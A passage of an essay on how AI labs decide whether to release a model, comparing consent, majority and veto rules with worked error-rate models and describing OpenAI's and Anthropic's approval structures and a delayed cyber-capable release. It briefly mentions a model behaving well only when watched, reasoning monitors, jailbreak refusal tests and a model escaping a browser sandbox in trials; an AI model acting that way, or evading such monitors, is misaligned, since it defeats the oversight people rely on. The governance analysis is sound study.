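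Good test results may not reassure an objector who suspects that the model behaves well only when watched, so the board needs to ask her what evidence would change her mind. She might accept a trial in which staff use the model for ordinary work while monitors record what it does. If she can't think of any evidence that would satisfy her, her objection could block the model for good. The Constitution requires an objector to try in good faith to find an amendment, but someone who tries honestly and fails has still followed that rule.

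The standards give very different results for the fifth objection, in which a member sincerely says that she can't support the board's aim while the whole field is moving so fast. If she explains this and calls it paramount, nobody has the authority to overrule her under Villines's corrected reading. Under the aim-based standard, her objection fails because she hasn't shown that this release would cause severe harm. But Rau and Koch-Gonzalez give nobody the power to strike it out, so the board would have to persuade her to withdraw it. Holacracy's facilitator would discard it under the third criterion, since the concern exists with or without the release.

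Her worry may still be right, but she should raise it with the people who set the lab's strategy, or with a government, unless she can connect it to this model. She could argue, for example, that the model would greatly speed up AI research, a danger that many safety frameworks already cover.

### Who has to prove what

Normally an objector points to evidence of harm, and the others look for a way to avoid that harm. This becomes harder when she objects because the evidence is missing. If the board demands proof that the model is dangerous, it asks her for a result that she says the tests were too weak to produce, but no lab will ever release a model if the board demands proof of safety instead.

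Holacracy offers a partial answer. Its *Governance Process* requires an objector to rely on presently known data or explain why the change is too risky even to try. This rule reflects what the same page calls a "slight bias toward experimentation". Facilitators have often taken that bias too far. In Cowan's *Raising Valid Objections*, the man who put the question about anticipated harm on the meeting card apologises for it, because it "has probably done more harm than good" by filtering out valid objections.

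Cowan says the test is whether the objector's data exist now or only in the future, not how confident she is. If a friend suggests a trip to the beach, "I have to pick up my kids in an hour" relies on present data, while "it will probably be too crowded" is a forecast. "We cannot rule it out" contains some of each. The board can check today that the testers had five days and poor tools, but the claim that attackers would use a capability the testers missed is a forecast.

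This suggests that the seventh member should have to say which capability worries her, why the tests could have missed it, what harm it could do and what evidence would settle the matter. Once she has, those who want the release should have to fill the gap in the evidence or show that the lab could contain the harm.

A model that passes a weak test may still be likely enough to be dangerous to justify the seventh member's objection. Suppose that 40 out of every 1,000 models like this one have the dangerous capability, and that the test never flags a harmless model. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, 980 models pass and 20 of them are dangerous, or about 2%. If it catches nine in ten, 964 pass and 4 are dangerous, or about 0.4%. If releasing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one, holding back is the better choice when the chance of danger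 is above 1%. The seventh member would then be right to object if the model had passed the first test, but wrong if it had passed the second.

She therefore has to show only that the test was poor enough to leave too much risk, not that the model is probably dangerous. Nobody knows the true figures for a new model, and the 40 in 1,000 is a guess, but the calculation at least shows why the board should ask how often its tests miss the capability.

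When members lack the data to settle a disputed claim, Sociocracy 3.0 advises them to rewrite the objection around that uncertainty and amend the proposal to include finding out the facts. For a model release, the timing of this work matters because if the lab runs the extra tests after launch, the public bears the risk in the meantime.

### Is a release safe enough to try?

The slogan "safe enough to try" can make ignorance count in favour of release. Sociocracy 3.0 takes it to mean that the members know of no consequences or risks they would do better to avoid, and a board that has done little testing knows of few risks. Holacracy's fourth criterion is a better test because it is based on whether significant harm could happen before the circle can adapt.

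Whether a trial period makes sense for a model depends first on how the lab releases it. If users reach the model through the company's servers, the company can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. It has no such control over published weights, so a trial period makes sense only when the model runs on its servers.

The same test results might therefore give the seventh member a decisive objection to publishing the weights and a much weaker one to a server release. The proposal in front of the board needs to specify which kind of release is planned. Switching from published weights to a server release is also an obvious way to integrate her objection.

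Even when the model runs on the lab's own servers, withdrawing it only prevents further use. An attacker who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw and still has any data they stole. So the lab has to detect misuse and cut off access before the attacker can do serious damage. Suppose staff review the logs once a week and need a day to withdraw the model. Misuse could then continue for eight days, which is too long if an attacker needs only three. Hourly automatic checks and a shut-off that takes an hour would reduce this to two hours, if the checks recognise the attack.

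A short trial with an agreed alarm figure, like the one the non-profit used for its newsletter, is also less reliable for a model release. Sociocracy For All's *Integrating objections in sociocracy* recommends a shorter trial especially when an objection seems vague and comes more from fear than from data. But while the non-profit could count its website visits and donations, a lab can't count attacks nobody has noticed, so a first month with no known attacks would be weaker evidence that the release was safe.

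The alarm also has to suspend access to the model, because under the usual sociocratic rule for reconsidering a decision, the model would otherwise stay available while the board debated. The board could write into its original decision that access stops as soon as monitors find a specified kind of misuse, and resumes only if the board consents again.

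## How often each decision rule errs

Premise 2 is that a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that a safety board should accept extra false alarms. To test it, we need to work out how many misses a lone objector prevents and how many false alarms she adds. The figures below come from a worked model with invented inputs. They show how the rules compare and which inputs matter most, but they do not estimate how often any real board errs.

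### Seven members who judge alone

Suppose each of the seven members studies a new model and, independently of the others, either objects or stays silent. Each member objects with probability 0.5 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is acceptable.

If any objection blocks the release, a dangerous model gets out only when all seven members miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128, so the rule stops 99.2% of dangerous models. It also stops 52.2% of acceptable models, because the chance that none of the seven members objects to an acceptable model is 0.9⁷, or 47.8%.

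Under majority vote, four of the seven members have to object to block a release. Each member is as likely to notice a danger as to miss it, so four or more object to exactly half of the dangerous models. For acceptable models, the chance of exactly *k* objections is C(7,*k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(7,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of seven. Adding this up for four through seven objections gives about a 0.3% chance of blocking an acceptable model.

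Under consent, only reasoned objections count. Suppose the board has a validity test that upholds 90% of objections to dangerous models, which are sound, and 20% of objections to acceptable models, which are unsound. The chance that a given member raises an objection that is upheld is then 0.45 for a dangerous model and 0.02 for an acceptable one. The rule now stops 1 − 0.55⁷, or 98.5%, of dangerous models and 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%, of acceptable ones.

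| What stops a release | Dangerous models stopped | Acceptable models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Four objections (majority vote) | 50% | 0.3% |
| Three objections | 77.3% | 2.6% |
| Two objections | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| One objection of any kind | 99.2% | 52.2% |
| One objection that passes the test | 98.5% | 13.2% |

The test removes three-quarters of the false alarms and lets very few extra dangerous models through. A dangerous model draws 3.5 objections on average, and only one has to survive the test to block the release. An acceptable model draws 0.7 on average, so there is often just one objection to dismiss.

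These results assume that the facilitator upholds 20% of unsound objections. A facilitator who checks only the form of an objection would probably uphold more. If the facilitator upheld 50% of them, the board would stop 30.2% of acceptable models.

The calculation also assumes a separate ruling on each objection. If all the objectors make the same point, one ruling decides all their objections. The board then stops 89.3% of dangerous models and 10.4% of acceptable ones, and a single mistaken ruling can release a dangerous model that five people objected to.

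### How much worse a miss has to be

Suppose 5% of the models that reach the release gate are dangerous, so 1,000 models include 50 dangerous ones and 950 acceptable ones. Majority voting releases 25 of the dangerous models and holds back about 3 of the acceptable ones. With no validity test, the single-objection rule releases 0.4 dangerous models on average and holds back 496 acceptable ones.

Switching from majority voting to the single-objection rule therefore prevents 24.6 misses and adds 493 false alarms, or about 20 false alarms for each miss prevented. The switch is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. With the validity test, the switch prevents 24.2 misses and adds 123 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 5 times as much harm.

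In general:

break-even ratio = (share of models that are acceptable ÷ share that are dangerous) × (extra share of acceptable models stopped ÷ extra share of dangerous models stopped)

Without the test, the break-even ratio is (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.519 ÷ 0.492), or about 20. It depends heavily on the first factor, the odds that a model is safe. If only 1% of models are dangerous, the break-even ratios rise to about 104 without the test and 26 with it. If 20% are dangerous, they fall to about 4 without the test and 1 with it. So a lab that fixes most of its dangerous models before they reach the board has less reason to let one member stop a release.

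If a false alarm delays the lab and its users by one month, a ratio of 20 means a miss is as bad as 20 such delays. Releasing a model that helps someone build a biological weapon would be far worse than that, unlike releasing one that occasionally gives rude answers. Premise 2 is therefore plausible when consent is compared with majority voting, as long as the board's aim covers only severe harm.

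A safety board could also require two objections, rather than one or a majority, to block a release. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives how many approvals a committee should require when its members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones, and when it should insist on unanimity. The one-objection and two-objection rules differ only when exactly one member objects, which in the worked model happens with 5.5% of dangerous models and 37.2% of acceptable ones. Blocking all of those releases is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 129 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. If the ratio is between about 14 and 129, the board does better to require two objections. With the validity test, one upheld objection is the best threshold once the ratio passes 27.

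The table illustrates this with the ratio of 99 from the earlier example for premise 2. It counts each false alarm as one unit of harm and each miss as 99.

| What stops a release | Misses per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objections (majority vote) | 25 | 2.6 | 2,478 |
| Two objections | 3.1 | 142 | 452 |
| One objection of any kind | 0.4 | 496 | 534 |
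| One objection that passes the test | 0.8 | 125 | 201 |
| The same, with one ruling for all objections | 5.4 | 99 | 629 |

Majority voting does worst by a wide margin. The single-objection rule does worse than the two-objection rule unless the board can screen objections well. If one ruling settles all the objections, screening does more harm than good at this ratio, because the judge's mistakes lead the board to release dangerous models more often than if it accepted every objection.

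### When everyone reads the same test results

The assumption that members judge independently comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* separates the claim that larger groups are more reliable from the claim that huge groups are infallible, and calls both controversial.

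In the worked model, each member has an even chance of noticing a danger, so a majority of any odd-sized board stops half of the dangerous models. A majority of seven would stop 71% of dangerous models if each member noticed 60% of dangers, but only 29% if each noticed 40%. Majority voting therefore does worse than a single member deciding alone when most members would overlook the danger, which is when a lone objector is most useful.

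Votes on a safety board are unlikely to be independent. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, all members vote on the same evidence. The board's seven members likewise read the same test results, so if the model hid a capability from the testers, all seven are likely to miss it.

The worked model can allow for this. Suppose the tests make 20% of dangerous models look acceptable, and each member objects to those with probability 0.1 and to the other 80% with probability 0.6. On average, a member still objects to half of the dangerous models. But the single-objection rule without a validity test now stops only 90.3% of them, so it misses 9.7% instead of 0.8%. Majority voting improves slightly, to 56.9%, because each member is more likely than not to object when the tests reveal the danger.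 The break-even ratio between the two rules rises from 20 to about 30.

If all seven members always drew the same conclusion from the results, every rule would stop 50% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a basic tension between voters' competence and their independence. On a safety board, giving every member the full test report informs them better but also gives them the same blind spots. A lab could reduce the problem by having separate teams test the model with different methods and assigning some board members to follow each team's work. This would probably improve the board's decisions more than adding an eighth member who reads the same report.

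### Larger boards

A larger board makes the single-objection rule stricter. Without the validity test, a board of three stops 87.5% of dangerous models and 27.1% of acceptable ones. A board of fifteen stops nearly all dangerous models, but also 79.4% of acceptable ones. Going from seven members to fifteen prevents less than one miss per hundred dangerous models and adds 27 false alarms per hundred acceptable ones. Even with the test, a board of fifteen stops 26.1% of acceptable models.

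Sah and Stiglitz found that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals rises by less than the number of new members. A larger board should therefore require more objections to block a release. In the worked model, with a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule blocks release at two objections on a board of seven and at four on a board of fifteen. A lab that wants one objection to be enough should keep the board small.

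The same mathematics applies to an organisation that requires several approvals in sequence. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy, since each level sees only what the level below has approved. A release that needs seven sign-offs has the same error rates as a board of seven on which anyone can object, even if nobody thinks of the managers as having vetoes. A hierarchy saves work because the first refusal ends the review. In the worked example, a dangerous model gets about two reviews on average and an acceptable one about five, whereas a board always does seven. But approval takes longer because the reviews happen one after another.

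### Why a member might keep quiet

So far, each member has objected whenever she saw a warning sign. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes what happens when jurors consider the effect of their votes. The jury must be unanimous to convict, so any juror can prevent a conviction, just as any member of a consent board can prevent a release. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to releasing a dangerous AI model.

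A juror with some evidence of innocence might reason that her vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably all seen evidence of guilt, which outweighs hers, so she votes to convict as well. When several jurors reason this way, they can convict an innocent person despite their evidence of innocence.

A board member could reason the same way. In the worked model, a warning sign raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 21%. But her objection decides the outcome only if the other six say nothing. If all six looked and saw no warning, the chance falls to 0.8%, which is below the 1% threshold for a ratio of 99, so she should keep quiet.

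That reasoning depends on the other six objecting whenever they see a warning. If they are all keeping quiet for the same reason, their silence is weak evidence about the model, and she should object after all. In the resulting balance, members who see a warning object some of the time, and none could improve the outcome by changing their behavior alone. At a ratio of 99, they would object 95% of the time, and the error rates would barely change. At a ratio of 20, they would object only 57% of the time, and the single-objection rule without a validity test would stop 90.4% of dangerous models and 33.7% of acceptable ones. Total harm would be about a sixth lower than if everyone objected at every warning, because the fall in false alarms outweighs the extra misses.

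Adding members does not solve the problem, because each member becomes more likely to stay silent. At a ratio of 20, a board of seven misses 9.6% of dangerous models, and a very large board misses about 12.5%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved a similar result for juries. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows, and it does not approach zero. If the rule instead requires a fixed smaller share of the votes, the chance of error approaches zero as the jury grows.

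Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this theory in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars they had been given. One jar held 70% red balls and the other 70% blue. Each person privately saw one ball from the group's jar and then voted. Some groups decided by majority. In others, one jar stood for a guilty verdict, and choosing it required a unanimous vote.

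Under unanimity, the theory predicted that people whose ball pointed to "innocent" would still vote "guilty" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The observed rates were 36% and 48%. Many people therefore voted against their own evidence, though less often than predicted in groups of six.

Groups of six convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The theory had predicted the opposite, with innocent defendants convicted about 19% of the time under unanimity and 7% under a majority of four. The researchers could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often. Under unanimity, one stray vote for "innocent" prevents a conviction, so random mistakes tend to protect the defendant. On a safety board, such mistakes would tend to prevent releases.

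The experiment's results on misses are reassuring, but the players were guessing the colour of a jar for small sums and didn't risk annoying colleagues or delaying a product launch.

Changing how the jury works can also remove jurors' reason to vote against their own evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials to the theory, so a jury that fails to agree does not automatically acquit. In a separate version, jurors can communicate to a limited extent before voting. In both versions, under general conditions, jurors do best by voting according to their own evidence, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

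If a block under consent leads to further tests and another decision, it is more like a mistrial than an acquittal. A member who sees a warning then only has to think that more testing is worth the delay, and doesn't have to be confident enough to stop the model for good. This is a reason to tie each block to a specific piece of work, and it weakens the case for allowing an objection that nobody can ever resolve.

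### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each act alone. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air, and nineteen decide it would do more harm than good. The twentieth is more optimistic and goes ahead. The more countries that can act, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate the benefits.

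In their model, each person estimates an action's value with a random error, which is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. They measure value in units of the typical error. If an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, four people are enough to create about an even chance that at least one of them takes it.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone can prevent an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. By the same calculation, if a release has a true value of +1 and any one of four members can block it, at least one will do so about half the time. With seven members, this happens 70% of the time, even though each wants only what is best for everyone.

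One remedy is for each member to ask what the release would be worth if she were the most pessimistic person in the group. The same reasoning leads a strategic juror to keep quiet. It raises members' threshold for acting alone, and the threshold increases with the size of the group. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally likely, a person in a group of four should act only if her estimate is at least 1, instead of whenever it is above zero. Someone deciding whether to block should therefore do so only if her estimate of the release's value is −1 or lower.

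That version of the model treats gains and losses symmetrically, but the value of releasing an AI model is probably lopsided, because most releases do a moderate amount of good and a few could do enormous harm. A board that leans towards blocking therefore loses less than the curse implies. The worked model accounts for this by giving misses more weight. At a ratio of 99 and with no validity test, requiring two objections to block a release still does better than requiring one. The curse is therefore a good reason not to let every objection count, but only a weak reason to use majority voting.

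Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority voting as another remedy. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one person's wild guess cannot decide the outcome. Their slogan for members who disagree is "comply in action, defy in thought," so the seventh member would keep her opinion and let the release go ahead. This works well if her estimate differs by chance, but badly if she is the only one who has found the problem.

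Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice to conform, which is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. This historical record is the main argument of a forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if scholars in the past were too deferential, the curse may have helped by pushing them the other way. Similarly, if members of a safety board tend to go along with a launch, a rule that leans towards blocking would offset some of that tendency, and advice to conform would make it worse.

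### What discussion and reasons change

At a consent meeting, the objector has to explain her objection, and the others can check what she has found. Most of these models leave out this distinctive feature of consent. Sah and Stiglitz, for example, assume that people cannot share everything they know and that each sends only one signal, approve or reject.

Discussion helps majority voting too. Suppose that when at least one member objects to a dangerous model, discussion persuades a majority to stop it 80% of the time. Majority voting would then stop about 79% of dangerous models instead of 50%. The more often good arguments change minds, the less the board gains from letting one member block a release. The single-objection rule still helps when one member has a sound argument that the others don't accept in time.

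Discussion also gives members less reason to keep quiet strategically, because they no longer have to guess what their colleagues have seen. In some of the jar experiments, people took a straw poll before the real vote, and most reported their ball honestly. The reaction round in a consent meeting could serve the same purpose, but taking turns is not enough by itself, since earlier theoretical work cited in *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that the paradox persists when jurors vote one after another. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

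If the most senior member says that the results look fine before the others have judged them, the others may stop looking for problems, and the board loses some of its independence. Members could avoid this by writing down their judgements and reasons before they meet.

Reasons are most useful for interpreting the silence of the other six members. In the worked model, the chance that the AI model is dangerous is 0.8% when one member objects. This assumes that the other six looked for the same problem and didn't find it. If only the objector read the transcripts of the cyber tests, her colleagues' silence is no evidence about cyber risk, and the chance is 21%. The vote is six to one in both cases, so the board has to ask her what she saw and ask the others whether they looked.

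## Who can stop a release at the leading labs today

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who study a model's risks give advice, and executives decide whether to release it. An adviser whose six colleagues all disagreed with her could put her objection in writing at either company, but she could not stop the release herself. OpenAI also has a committee of directors that can stop a release the executives want. At Anthropic, one senior staff member can probably do the same.

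### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's procedure. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under the framework, a release goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
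2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can first ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report and estimate the risk that would remain.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence that the safeguards work, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions.
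5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

The fourth step resembles integration, because the group can answer a worry by proposing changes to the release. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. The group recommends release when it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, so it can withhold its recommendation without proof of danger.

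However, a single doubtful member has no formal power. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. If six members favor release and the seventh objects, the chair can take either side, so a lone objector controls the recommendation only if she is the chair. OpenAI's leadership appoints both the chair and the members.

Even a unanimous recommendation against release does not bind the chief executive. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A filibuster delays a vote in a legislature by talking without end. The clause therefore rules out even a suspensive objection, which stops a release only for a limited time or until a higher body rules on it.

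The group makes the final decision on two narrower matters. It approves the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear.

Whether an objection is relevant at OpenAI depends on which document sets the aim. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A member who feared a cyberattack that might kill 200 people would therefore have a relevant objection under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

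In the newer document, OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The company therefore already accepts "we cannot rule it out" as a reason, but no individual adviser can insist on it. The document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment.

### The committee that can halt a release

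OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company's business. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee's power became more explicit in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and secured commitments in return for letting it proceed. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may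 consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee can stop a release even if the model stays below every threshold, which helps an objector whose worry doesn't fit the framework's categories. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, so a model that often deceived its users might not cross any threshold.

How the committee votes is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's restructuring, calls on the company to publish the document that defines the committee's authority. That document is a "Unanimous Written Consent", which in company law is a resolution that all the directors sign instead of holding a meeting. The name doesn't show that the committee itself decides by consent in the sociocratic sense.

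It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee acts. The Delaware statement describes a power to halt, while Not For Private Gain describes a contractual right of approval, but OpenAI has not published the contract. If the committee split evenly, a release would go ahead if the committee only had a power to halt, but would wait if its approval were required.

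The worked model of error rates gives a sense of how much this matters. In that model, each person independently objects to half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the acceptable ones. Suppose the committee still has four members, as it did when OpenAI announced its membership in 2024, and reviews each release after the chief executive approves it.

| Committee's rule | Dangerous models stopped | Acceptable models stopped |
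|---|---|---|
| No committee; the chief executive decides alone | 50% | 10% |
| Three of four must vote to halt | 66% | 10% |
| Three of four must vote to approve | 84% | 15% |
| One objection halts the release | 97% | 41% |

Requiring a vote to approve each release provides much of the protection that letting one objection block it would. If 5% of models are dangerous, replacing a vote to halt with a vote to approve is worthwhile once releasing a dangerous model is more than about 4 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Going further and letting one objection block a release is worthwhile only above a ratio of about 40. These inputs are invented, and real directors would not judge independently, since they get much of their information from the same executives. But a lab that doesn't want to let each director block a release could still require the committee's approval for every release.

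### Anthropic's two approvals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with carrying out the policy. Experts within the company draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks outside experts to comment too. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve any deployment plans that follow from it.

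This is close to consent between two people, but consensus describes it better. Both must approve a release, and the policy has no tie-break, so on its natural reading either of them can stop a release by refusing. The one who refuses doesn't have to name a harm, and the other doesn't have to look for a change that would remove the problem.

The lack of a tie-break rule could matter a great deal. With the same invented inputs, if either the chief executive or the officer can refuse a release, together they stop 75% of dangerous models and 19% of acceptable ones. If the chief executive's view wins whenever they disagree, the figures fall to 50% and 10%, the same as if the chief executive decided alone. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them, and the officer's refusal is a weaker safeguard if the chief executive can replace them.

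The joint approval applies to the Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't expressly require both people to approve it. The officer's general duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, so the officer could presumably refuse a release between two reports, though the policy doesn't specify which decisions are relevant.

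The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors, normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

That makes four approvals. If the board and the Trust each count as one more independent judge, the four together stop 94% of dangerous models and 34% of acceptable ones. The real gain would be smaller because all four would read the same report. The policy doesn't specify a voting rule for either body or who decides whether marginal risk plays "a major role". If the chief executive and the officer decide this themselves, they can influence whether they need the extra approvals by how they present their argument.

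An objector's written comments may reach higher levels at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer receive the internal feedback with the report, and after deciding, they pass the feedback on to the board and the Trust. OpenAI's framework requires a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning but does not provide for a dissenting opinion.

At least 200 Anthropic employees can also read the full report, and the Trust can ask for an outside review. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't hold back a release. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days but has not yet committed to waiting for the comments before the board and the Trust do their own review.

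The companies also differ in who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides on them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A chief executive who wanted to release a blocked model by rewriting the policy would therefore need more people to agree at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

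| Body | Part in a release | Can it stop a release? | Is one member's objection enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No | No |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Decides | Yes | Yes, as the sole decision-maker |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees | Yes | Not public |
| Anthropic's experts and internal reviewers | Draft and criticise the Risk Report | No | No |
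| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report and deployment plans | Yes | Probably, since the policy has no tie-break |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approve when marginal risk plays a major role | Yes, in that case | The policy gives no voting rule |

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers are further from consent, or at least less clear about who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%, so companies could improve their governance without inventing new methods.

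Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, though Microsoft mentioned a similar role. The scores measure companies' written commitments, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

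The companies' 2025 frameworks mostly leave the decision to management. Google DeepMind's allows the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Microsoft's gives the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance or their delegates, and Meta's gives it to a leadership team. In its framework, xAI planned to assign each major risk an owner, to whom a worried colleague could bring an objection. But responsibility for a risk does not by itself give the owner the power to stop a launch.

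### Delays and a missed review

A safety board can object only to releases that reach it. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major new models before either company deployed them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test the board had not reviewed beforehand.

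No decision rule on the board would have affected that test, because the members had nothing to vote on or object to. A lab that adopted consent would also have to prevent anyone from giving users access to a model, even in a small trial, without the board's recorded decision. For example, the people who operate the servers could check for that record before they switch a model on.

OpenAI's present committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct. According to the trial transcript, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, he said the committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it caused a delay by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

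The informal delays are closer to consent decision-making than the formal ones. If a director asks what the testers did about a particular weakness, the launch may wait for an answer without a vote, so the question is in effect a suspensive objection. But it is unclear from Kolter's testimony, as quoted, whether one director's question was enough to cause a delay or whether the committee had to agree to ask it.

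Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that were easy to accept. The two formal requests are also hard to interpret without the total number of releases, which the report does not give. Kolter was describing his own committee in a case about his organisation, though he was testifying in court. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts the testimony as evidence that the power works, but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee used it.

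### How OpenAI changed the Astra release

Kolter testified three months before OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, so his two formal requests cannot include that case. In its statement of 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in Astra and that it had rated its previous models no higher than High. At the time, it also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the statement.

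Further tests removed the doubt about the model's capability, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a web browser's protective barrier and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

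A board member who had objected on 7 August that "we cannot rule it out" would therefore have been right about the capability. One case is little guide to how often such objections are right, but here a few weeks of work produced the evidence that the first tests lacked.

OpenAI changed the release in several ways while it waited:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
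- It added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorised.
- It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Security defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

These changes look a lot like integration. OpenAI planned to release a powerful model, and the worry was that attackers would use its cyber skills. OpenAI then amended the plan, keeping most of the release but withholding the part that caused the worry. It also accepted a drawback, warning that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

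The main difference is who decided the changes were good enough. In a sociocratic circle, the person who objected could say in a new consent round that the amended proposal still didn't address her concern. OpenAI reported on 1 September that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It didn't say whether anyone who had been worried in August agreed.

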